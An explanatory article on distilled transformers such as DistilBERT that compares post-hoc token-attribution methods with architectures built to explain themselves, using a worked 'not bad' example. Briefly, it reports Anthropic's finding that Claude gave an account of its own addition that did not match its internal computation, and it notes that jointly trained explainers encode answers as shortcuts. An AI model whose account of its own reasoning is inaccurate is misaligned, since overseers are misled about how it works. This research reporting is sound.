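# Post-hoc explanations of distilled transformers compared with architectures that explain themselves

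## What is a distilled transformer, and what are the two ways to explain one?

A transformer is a type of neural network, and almost every current language model is one. Large transformers cost a lot to run, so developers often train a smaller one, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student is called a distilled transformer. DistilBERT, which the software company Hugging Face released in 2019, is a well-known example. Developers use it mainly to sort text into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews.

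DistilBERT has 66 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can tell why it produced a particular output by reading them. There are two ways to explain a model's output. Analysts can compute a post-hoc explanation for the finished model, usually by scoring how much each input word contributed. Or designers can give the network a built-in explanation by making it compute its output from the same quantities that people read as the explanation. Researchers disagree about which kind explains a model's decisions more accurately.

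### How a transformer classifies a sentence

Before a transformer processes a sentence, a small program cuts it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention. For every token, the network computes a set of weights over the tokens in the text and mixes information from their vectors in those proportions. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own set of weights. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector that came in.

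This mixing makes it hard to explain the output word by word. In "not a bad film", the vector at the position of "bad" soon also carries information about "not", and after a few layers no vector represents only one word.

After the last layer, a classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one logit exceeds another by *x*, its class is *e*^*x* times as probable.

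### How distillation works

Ordinary training gives a classifier the right answer for each example. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) points out that a trained classifier's output contains more information than this. An image model may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. Such ratios show how the model generalises, and a student model trained to match them learns far more from each example than it would from the label alone.

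The difficulty is that probabilities so close to zero hardly affect training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided each logit *z* by a number *T*, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$p_i^{T} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and higher values flatten the distribution. In a three-class example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 become 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14 at a temperature of 3. The ranking stays the same, but the student gets a usable signal about the two unlikely classes.

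Training then pushes the student's softened distribution towards the teacher's. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, write the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as a Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over the training inputs *x*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_i p_{t,i}^{T}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{t,i}^{T}(x)}{p_{s,i}^{T}(x)}\right]$$

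Here *p*<sub>t</sub> is the teacher's distribution and *p*<sub>s</sub> the student's. The loss is zero only when the two agree on every class. Hinton and colleagues used the cross-entropy, −Σ *p*<sub>t</sub> log *p*<sub>s</sub>, which trains the student in the same way because it differs from the divergence only by an amount that depends on the teacher. Where they had correct labels, they added a second term, with less weight, that compares the student's predictions at a temperature of 1 with those labels. They also multiplied the teacher term by *T*², because its gradients (the signals that adjust the parameters) shrink in proportion to 1/*T*². At very high temperatures, training with the teacher term amounts to matching the teacher's logits directly.

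Their test on images of handwritten digits shows how much this can transfer. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with plain training made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set after they corrected one constant in its score for that digit.

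The loss compares only outputs, so a student can learn to match the teacher's outputs while computing them differently. Haskins and Adams found that students discard some of the teacher's components and rely more heavily on fewer.

### How DistilBERT was made

BERT, the teacher in this case, is a transformer that Google released in 2018. Google trained it mainly by hiding words in text and having it predict them. Users then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of their own task.

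Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, cut BERT's twelve layers to six. They initialized the student, DistilBERT, by copying every second layer of BERT, which is possible because both networks use vectors of the same length. They then trained it on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, using three losses together. The distillation loss compares the student's softened probabilities for a hidden word with BERT's. (The paper's formula for this loss omits a necessary minus sign.) The masked-word loss is BERT's own training objective. The cosine loss aligns the direction of the student's internal vectors with BERT's, so DistilBERT is trained partly to resemble BERT internally.

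The team removed parts of the training method one at a time and measured the average score on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks. The score fell by 2.96 points without the distillation loss, 1.46 without the cosine loss and 0.31 without the masked-word loss. It fell by 3.69 points when the model started from random numbers, a larger drop than removing any single loss caused.

| | BERT-base | DistilBERT |
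|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 million | 66 million |
| Time for one pass over a test set on a CPU | 668 s | 410 s |
| GLUE average | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 93.46 | 92.82 |
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST-2) | 92.7 | 91.3 |
| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 69.3 | 59.9 |

The "60% faster" figure for DistilBERT refers to speed; its running time is about 39% shorter than BERT's. The 97% of BERT's performance that it retains is based on average scores, and the gap varies by task. The two models are close on sentiment, but on the entailment task RTE, where guessing between the two answers scores about 50, DistilBERT loses roughly half of BERT's margin over chance.

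DistilBERT learned only to imitate BERT at filling in hidden words. A developer who wants a sentiment classifier can fine-tune it on labelled reviews without needing a teacher model trained on sentiment. Sanh and colleagues tried a second round of distillation for question answering, using a BERT already trained on that task as the teacher, and performance improved modestly.

Developers still fine-tune DistilBERT. *Annotate Rhetorical Relations with INCEpTION* (2025), for example, trains it to label how parts of a text relate to one another. But most of the activity has moved to larger models. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes distillation as a dominant low-cost route to specialised abilities, in which developers collect step-by-step reasoning from frontier models and fine-tune smaller open models on it. According to *Knowledge Distillation for LLM-Based Human Activity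 Recognition in Homes* (2026), the aim may be to move abilities from proprietary models to open ones or to save computing. Many small models run directly on phones and other devices, and *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) lists quick responses and offline use as the advantages. A student trained only on a teacher's text does not receive the teacher's full probabilities, so the formula above does not describe its training.

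### Distilling to shrink a model and distilling to explain it

Some researchers use the word "distillation" more broadly. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) uses it for any transfer from a cumbersome model to a convenient one, where "convenient" can mean readable as well as small. *Distilling a Deep Neural Network into a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang Fuzzy Inference System* (2020) applies the same softened-output loss to a student made of if-then rules.

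The training can look identical, but the student ends up in a different position. DistilBERT replaces BERT: it makes the decisions from then on, and it is itself a black box in need of explanation. A surrogate is a simple model that an analyst fits to a complicated one in order to describe it, while the complicated one goes on making the decisions. (If the rules took over the decisions, they would be an interpretable model in their own right and no longer a surrogate.)

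A surrogate can reproduce a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can make a model that uses only those two features appear to use race. Rudin argues that the surrogate could not show which features COMPAS used, without claiming that COMPAS is fair.

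### The test that separates post-hoc from built-in

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes built-in from post-hoc explanations by whether the interpretable parts lie on the "critical computation path", so that changing them changes the output. Suppose DistilBERT classes "a dull, lifeless film" as negative, and an analyst applies a post-hoc scoring method such as LIME or SHAP and gets 0.6 for "dull". Changing the 0.6 to 0 doesn't affect the prediction, because the network doesn't use that number. A network with a built-in explanation might instead compute a number for each word and add the numbers to get the logit. Setting the number for "dull" to zero would then change the logit by exactly that amount.

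The line between post-hoc and built-in explanations is not perfectly sharp. Every internal number in DistilBERT also lies on the path to its output, but people can't read those numbers. The distinction therefore depends heavily on what "interpretable" means, and Lipton (2016) had already shown in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* how loosely people use the word. A deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder for a person to follow than a compact neural network. Some hybrid models send part of their information through concepts with human names and the rest through a side channel. Gao and colleagues count these as built-in, but concede that their explanations match the computation less closely. They class experiments in which researchers switch off components of a trained network as post-hoc, because the analysis comes from outside a model that is already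 fixed.

### Convincing explanations and true ones

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output, and its plausibility is how convincing people find it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing the two, because an explanation can have either one without the other.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) illustrates the difference by tracing how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. The researchers found parallel paths inside the network, one that approximates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. That explanation is clear and its method is valid, but it doesn't match what the tracing found. Anthropic cautions that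 its technique captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts, so the tracing is strong evidence but not a full record. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that a model produces such an explanation in a separate computation that starts from the answer already given, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever produced the answer.

A wrong explanation of addition harms nobody, but a wrong explanation can do harm when someone relies on it to make a serious decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They conclude that human opinion of an explanation cannot serve as a test of its faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough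 to judge would not need the explanation. Because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, they also propose judging how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than simply whether it is faithful.

### The dispute over which kind to use

Rudin holds that for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, people should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. One of her arguments is that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. This argument is strongest against surrogates that stand in for a whole model. A narrower statement, such as "without the word 'dull' the prediction changes", can be true and still leave out most of the model. Rudin replies that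 explanations often leave out too much to be useful. She shows heat maps of a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. They mark the region that matters without showing what the network does with it, and scores on words have the same limitation.

Her other argument is empirical. Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for short lists of rules, produced three rules based on age, sex and prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret the results and correct the data brought significant improvements.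 Both problems involve tables of meaningful variables, however, and Rudin makes her strongest claim about that kind of data. For images she says only that some forms of interpretability come without a loss of accuracy. Her evidence doesn't show whether a readable text classifier can match DistilBERT.

Defenders of post-hoc methods point out that they work on models people already have. Lipton sees an advantage in being able to interpret an opaque model afterwards "without sacrificing predictive performance". Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, add that courts and bank auditors examine models after the fact anyway, and that designing an interpretable model is task-specific work which industry rarely does. A company already using a fine-tuned DistilBERT can apply post-hoc methods without retraining it. These arguments show that post-hoc methods are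 easier to apply and usable on more models, but they give no reason to think the explanations are true. Lipton himself warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may end up with misleading ones. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) takes a middle position, recommending the interpretable model wherever it is accurate enough and accepting that in many cases it is not.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), a position paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and the three researchers who wrote the post-hoc survey, is more sceptical than the survey. It argues that both camps took faithfulness for granted. Advocates of built-in explanations believe that only models designed for explanation can be explained, and they tend to treat the design as proof that the explanations are faithful. Yet often only part of the network is readable. Attention weights, for instance, lie on the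 path to the output, but they apply to vectors that already blend several words, so a large weight at the position of "bad" need not mean that the word "bad" mattered. On the post-hoc side, the paper describes a cycle in which researchers propose a scoring method and others then debunk it. Methods that are all supposed to be faithful disagree with one another, and how well a method does depends on the model and the task.

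Madsen and colleagues outline three ways to get accurate explanations. Developers could train a model so that an existing explanation method becomes accurate for it. They could train it to handle missing words, so that deleting words becomes a fair test of an explanation. Or they could have the model state its own reasons, though Madsen and colleagues have little confidence in this option because the training examples come from people who cannot see how the model works. Madsen has worked on the word-deletion approach himself, so the paper is not neutral about the alternatives. It does report problems with them, including in systems that train an explainer and a predictor together, where the explainer often learns to encode the answer in the words it selects. The predictor can then recover the answer without evaluating the evidence.

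## How do post-hoc methods score the words in an input?

Most post-hoc methods for text produce token attributions, which are scores for how much each input token contributed to a prediction. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) sorts explanation methods partly by how much access to the model they need. A black-box method needs only inputs and outputs, so an analyst can use it on a model that another company hosts. A white-box method also needs access to the model's internals.

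The word "contributed" is vague, and each method gives it a different precise meaning. The differences are easiest to see on a function small enough to work out by hand. Let *n* be 1 when "not" is present and 0 when it is absent, and let *b* do the same for "bad". Suppose a sentiment model computes this score, where positive numbers mean a favourable text:

$$f(n,b) = -2b + 3nb$$

| Text | *n* | *b* | Score |
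|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "bad" | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| "not bad" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this model, "bad" is unfavourable and "not" reverses it. An attribution method has to describe the score of 1 for "not bad" by giving each word one number.

### Occlusion

Occlusion measures how much the score changes when one word disappears:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

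Here *x* is the full text, the second term is the score without word *i*, and φ is the attribution. Removing "not" leaves "bad" and lowers the score from 1 to −2, so "not" gets +3. Removing "bad" leaves "not" and lowers the score from 1 to 0, so "bad" gets +1.

The method is black-box. It runs the model once on the full text and once more for each token, so a text of 100 tokens takes 101 runs. The analyst must also choose what to put in place of each token. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) replaced each token in turn with a symbol for unknown words and recorded the change in the probability of the correct class. For BERT and DistilBERT, a natural substitute is the mask token that hid words during training. A poor substitute can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and the score may then change for that reason alone.

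Occlusion also misses duplicated evidence. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word is enough for a negative verdict, removing only one has almost no effect, so both words get a score near zero.

### Gradient times input

One run per token becomes slow on long texts. The gradient gives a rough answer for all tokens at once. It is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, and each slope says how fast the output would change if that number changed slightly. Since a token enters the network as an embedding, the method multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds the results:

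$$\phi_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x)\cdot x_i$$

In the example, the slope for *n* is 3*b* = 3, and the slope for *b* is −2 + 3*n* = 1. Both inputs equal 1, so "not" again gets +3 and "bad" gets +1. These scores match occlusion because the function is a straight line in each variable when the other is fixed, so the slope at 1 equals the change from 0 to 1. A transformer's output curves, so the two methods can give different scores.

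The calculation requires access to gradients and takes one forward pass (an ordinary run) and one backward pass (from the output back to the input). The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of tokens, but each pass takes longer on a longer text. The analyst doesn't choose a baseline, but multiplying by the embedding in effect extends the slope to an embedding of zeros.

That extension can be badly misleading where the function flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays there. At *x* = 2 its slope is zero, so gradient times input gives *x* a score of zero, even though raising *x* from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer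 Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that gradients explain the derivatives of a logit, not the logit itself.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to average the slope over a straight route from a baseline input *x*′ to the actual input *x*. They call the method integrated gradients:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

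The variable α is the fraction of the route covered so far. For the function that flattens out, the slope is 1 on the first half of the route from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct total.

For "not bad" with the empty text as baseline, *n* and *b* both equal α along the route. The slope for *n* is 3α, which averages 1.5, and the slope for *b* is −2 + 3α, which averages −0.5. These averages are the scores for "not" and "bad", and they add up to 1, the difference between the scores of the input and the baseline. Integrated gradients always add up to this difference, a property called completeness. When a token is represented by an embedding, the analyst adds up the results for all the embedding's numbers to get one score for the token.

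In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over *m* points, calculating one gradient at each, so the number of gradient calculations doesn't depend directly on the number of tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

The baseline is harder to choose. For text they recommend an embedding of zeros, which corresponds to no actual word, because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Other analysts use mask tokens. The choice can change the result completely. If the baseline in the example is "bad" instead of the empty text, only *n* changes along the route, so "not" gets +3 and "bad" gets 0. Those numbers correctly account for the difference in score between "not bad" and "bad", but not between "not bad" and the empty text. Arras and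 colleagues object that an analyst who doesn't already know the right explanation has no criterion for choosing such settings. The objection applies more strongly to the baseline than to the number of points, because an analyst can tell that there are too few points when the total fails to add up.

### LIME's local linear fit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate to the model near one input. For text, the program creates many variants of the input by removing random sets of words, and runs the model on each. It records every variant as a list *z*′ of ones and zeros that shows which words remain. It then fits a linear model *g*, in which each word has a fixed weight, by making this sum as small as possible:

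$$\sum_{z'} \pi(z')\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(z')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *z* is the text that *z*′ describes, and *D* is its distance from the original text. The factor π gives closer variants more influence, and σ sets how quickly that influence falls with distance. The word weights in *g* are the explanation. To keep it readable, LIME selects a limited number of words and then fits weights only for those.

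LIME is a black-box method whose running time depends on the number of input variants it samples. With 5,000 variants, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. A longer text has more possible variants, so the same number of samples covers a smaller share of them.

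The example has only four variants, so a linear model with a constant term can use all of them. If they have equal weight, the best fit gives "not" +1.5 and "bad" −0.5. If the full text has weight 1, each one-word text 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the best fit gives "not" +2.4 and "bad" +0.4. The sign of "bad" therefore depends on the weights, which are a setting of the method. Neither fit is exact, because a linear model cannot represent a word that reverses another. The first predicts a score of 0.25 for "not bad" and the second predicts 0.8, while the true score is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too non-linear, even close to the input, for any faithful linear explanation to exist. They suggest measuring the fit on the variants and showing the result to the user.

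Even a rough fit can expose a serious fault in a classifier. One classifier in the LIME paper distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Shapley values

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to text, the calculation begins with no words, adds them one at a time and records how much each addition changes the score. Since the result depends on the order, a word's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. That is how *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) defines it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*,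 also give the equivalent formula over sets of words:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all words in the text and *S* is a set of words already present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

The words in "not bad" can be added in two orders. If "not" comes first, it leaves the model's output unchanged, and "bad" then raises it by 1. If "bad" comes first, it lowers the output by 2, and "not" then raises it by 3. Averaging each word's effect over the two orders gives "not" a score of +1.5 and "bad" a score of −0.5.

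Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores, plus a constant for the empty input, must add up to the model's output. An absent word must score zero. And if the model changes so that a word's effect stays the same or grows in every context, the word's score must not fall. The proof applies only once the analyst has defined "absent". Their method, SHAP, handles absent inputs by averaging the model's output over their possible values, given the inputs that are present. That average is hard to calculate, so they approximate it by treating the inputs as independent or by filling each gap with an average value. For text, analysts often fill the gaps with mask tokens.

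An exact calculation needs the score of every subset of the words. There are over a million subsets for 20 tokens and over a billion for 30. A program can instead sample random orders, at a cost of about one model run per token for each order, so 100 orders of a 100-token text take about 10,000 runs. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses LIME's regression with different importance factors, where *M* is the number of words and |*z*′| is the number that remain:

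$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

The factor is infinite for the full text and the empty one, so the fit must match the model exactly on both. The regression gives the exact Shapley values when fitted to all subsets and an estimate when fitted to a sample. Lundberg and Lee found that fitting to a sample needed fewer model runs than sampling orders for similar accuracy. *AtMan* (2023) states that LIME and SHAP need several hundred thousand forward passes, which is impractical for a large language model. Users can choose a smaller sample, but the estimates become less reliable.

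### Why "bad" changes sign

Occlusion and gradient times input gave "bad" a score of +1, while Shapley values and integrated gradients from zero gave it −0.5. All four calculations were correct, but the methods differ in how they treat the term 3*nb*, an effect that the two words have only together. The first two methods credit "bad" with all of that term, and the other two credit it with half.

Occlusion and gradient times input score each word while the other is present. "Bad" therefore gets its own −2 plus the whole joint effect of +3, for a score of +1. "Not" also gets the whole +3. The two scores add up to 4 because both include the full joint effect. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the joint effect equally between the words, so "bad" gets −2 + 1.5, or −0.5.

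The +1 is the right number for predicting the effect of deleting "bad" from this sentence, because the score would fall by 1, while the −0.5 is the right number for dividing the final score among the words. Neither pair of numbers shows that "not" reverses "bad", which is the most useful fact about the model. Describing that takes a separate number for the combination. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that their method addresses neither the interactions between inputs nor the logic of the network.

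Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree too. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with value 1, since it determines the output all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input half the credit, since the output stays at zero until both are present. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Both sets of scores sum to the change in output from the baseline, so a correct sum cannot show that an attribution is right.

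### Attention weights and attention rollout

All the methods above treat the network as a function from inputs to a score. Analysts can also look at how a transformer moves information between tokens, most simply by reading its attention weights. A BERT-style classifier makes its decision from the vector of a special token at the start of the text, so the analyst looks at how much attention that token gives to each of the others. The network has already computed these weights, so reading them requires no baseline and no extra run.

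Researchers classify attention weights differently. Madsen and colleagues list attention as intrinsic, or built in, because it is part of the architecture. Abnar and Zuidema call their own methods post hoc, and these process the weights after the fact.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, then compared its attention weights with occlusion scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but only −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. In these later layers, each vector already blends information from several words.

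They proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the original tokens. The procedure first averages the attention matrix *W* of each layer over the heads. To allow for the input that each layer adds to its output, it mixes *W* equally with the identity matrix *I*, which stands for a token keeping its own information. It then multiplies the matrices from the first layer upwards:

$$A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,W^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I,\qquad \tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}\tilde{A}^{(\ell-1)}$$

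Suppose that in each of two layers "not" attends only to itself, while "bad" gives 60% of its attention to "not" and 40% to itself. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix changes the shares for "bad" to 30% and 70%. After the second layer, the share of "not" in the vector at the position of "bad" is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, which leaves 0.49 for "bad" itself.

In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with occlusion from 0.29 to 0.71, but on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier its agreement with gradients was weak. Rollout's computation for one output position grows with the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens. Abnar and Zuidema also tested attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the greatest possible flow back to each token. Its correlation was 0.70, but its computation grows with the fourth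 power of the number of tokens.

Rollout leaves out much of the model's computation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that rollout describes how information propagates through attention, not exactly how the network's internal vectors change. The shares it gives to words are never negative, so they cannot mark a word as evidence against the prediction. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that the shares are also the same whichever class has the highest logit. An analyst who wants to know why a review was classified as positive rather than negative gets the same list of words for both classes.

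### Propagation methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats the division down to the input tokens. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed in the forward pass. For a layer that computes weighted sums, Arras and colleagues give the rule as

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

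*R* is the relevance of a unit, *z* its value and *w* the weight of a connection. The small number ε prevents division by zero. If a unit with value 1 and relevance 1 received +3 from one input and −2 from another, it passes relevance of 3 back to the first and −2 to the second. Except for the effects of ε and biases (constants that layers add to their sums), the total relevance stays the same at every layer and the token scores add up to the logit.

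Transformers multiply attention weights by vectors in every layer, and LRP needs a separate rule for these products. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already found that DeepLIFT, a related method, failed to produce meaningful results on recurrent networks that multiply internal signals. Arras and colleagues describe two rules for transformers. The standard version of LRP treats each attention weight as a constant and gives all the relevance to the vector. A newer version, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the weight and the vector, then traces the weight's share back to the tokens that determined the weight.

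The two rules lead to different explanations of "not bad". The product 3*nb* has a relevance of 3. If *n* is treated as a constant, all of that relevance goes to "bad", which ends with +1, and "not" gets 0. If the two factors split it equally, "not" gets +1.5 and "bad" gets −0.5, which are also their Shapley values. A transformer could handle negation this way, with "not" affecting the attention weights. A method that holds those weights constant would give "not" no credit for its main effect.

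LRP needs full access to the network and a rule for every type of layer, but only one forward and one backward pass. Programmers can implement it as gradient times input with altered slopes at the attention, normalisation and activation steps, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does. In a network whose only non-linear function is ReLU, the rule above gives the same scores as gradient times input.

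Sundararajan and colleagues criticise LRP because it can give the same words different scores in two networks that produce identical outputs for every input. They regard this as a defect because an attribution divides up credit for the output. The criticism is weaker if the aim is to explain how a network computes its output, because two networks can reach the same outputs by different routes, and different explanations could then be correct. But the scores may differ only because of an arbitrary choice of LRP rule.

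DecompX works in the forward direction. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, wanted to avoid the loss of information in rollout, which reduces the effect of one token on another to a single number. Their method splits the vector at each position *i* and layer ℓ into one part for each of the *N* input tokens:

$$x_i^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

DecompX then carries the parts through the network separately. Attention mixes them using the weights from the actual run, which the method holds constant. Activation functions are harder because they are not linear. Suppose a unit receives +3 from "not" and −2 from "bad", a total of 1, and BERT's activation function turns 1 into 0.84. DecompX multiplies both parts by 0.84, giving 2.52 and −1.68, which still add up to the correct output. Finally, the parts pass through the classifier, which gives every token a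 positive or negative score for each class. The scores for a class add up to its logit.

The biases belong to no token, so DecompX divides each one among the parts according to how strongly it aligns with them. Modarressi and colleagues found that this hardly changed the tokens' ranking, but it shifted the zero point and so helped determine which tokens counted as evidence against the prediction. Including the classifier had a much larger effect. In one pair of sentences that the model labelled as entailment, older methods highlighted "or bolted", which was important only for the rival label, contradiction. DecompX needs no baseline, but it needs a vector for every pair of tokens. For a text of 100 tokens, that is 10,000 vectors per layer, compared with 100 in the model itself.

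The table lists what each method requires for a text of *n* tokens. It also gives the method's scores for "not bad" if the method applies to a plain function.

| Method | Access | Stand-in for an absent word | Cost | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs | Unknown-word or mask token | *n* + 1 runs | +3 | +1 |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | Zero vector (implied) | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | +3 | +1 |
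| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Chosen baseline, often zeros | *m* forward and backward passes | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| LIME | Outputs | Deletion | 1 run per variant | +1.5 to +3 | −0.5 to +1 |
| Shapley values | Outputs | Average value or mask token | 2<sup>*n*</sup> runs, or about *n* per sampled order | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | None | 1 forward pass | n/a | n/a |
| LRP, *n* held constant | All internals | None | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0 | +1 |
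| LRP, equal split | All internals | None | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| DecompX | All internals | None | 1 forward pass with *n* vectors per position | n/a | n/a |

The LIME figures are for importance factors that stay equal or fall with distance from the full text.

### What changes for models that generate text

A text generator chooses one token, appends it to the text and runs again to choose the next. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that a classifier needs one set of scores per text, but a generator needs a new set for every token it produces. An answer of 200 tokens needs 200 sets, and the last set covers the prompt and the first 199 tokens of the answer.

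The analyst must also decide which output to explain, since the model produces a logit for every token in a vocabulary of many thousands. Arras and colleagues explained the difference between two logits, such as those for the singular and plural forms of a verb, to show why the model scored one form higher. Attention rollout also needs an adjustment for generators. Their tokens can attend only to earlier positions, so the first tokens receive attention from all the later ones and rollout scores them too high. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for how many positions each token can attend to.

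Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, address the cost. A generator calculates a token's logit by multiplying its final internal vector by a fixed vector for that token, the unembedding vector. Their method carries this vector *t* backwards through the network. At each layer it works out which direction in the layer's input would raise the logit:

$$t_{\mathrm{mid}}^{(\ell)}=t^{(\ell+1)}+g_{\mathrm{ff}}\bigl(t^{(\ell+1)}\bigr),\qquad t^{(\ell)}=t_{\mathrm{mid}}^{(\ell)}+g_{\mathrm{att}}\bigl(t_{\mathrm{mid}}^{(\ell)}\bigr)$$

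The functions *g* are linear approximations of the feed-forward and attention steps, run in reverse. At the bottom of the network, each input token's score is the product of its embedding and the vector that reaches its position. In the attention step, half the weight goes to the content that attention moved and half to the tokens that determined where it moved, so a word like "not" can get credit for redirecting attention.

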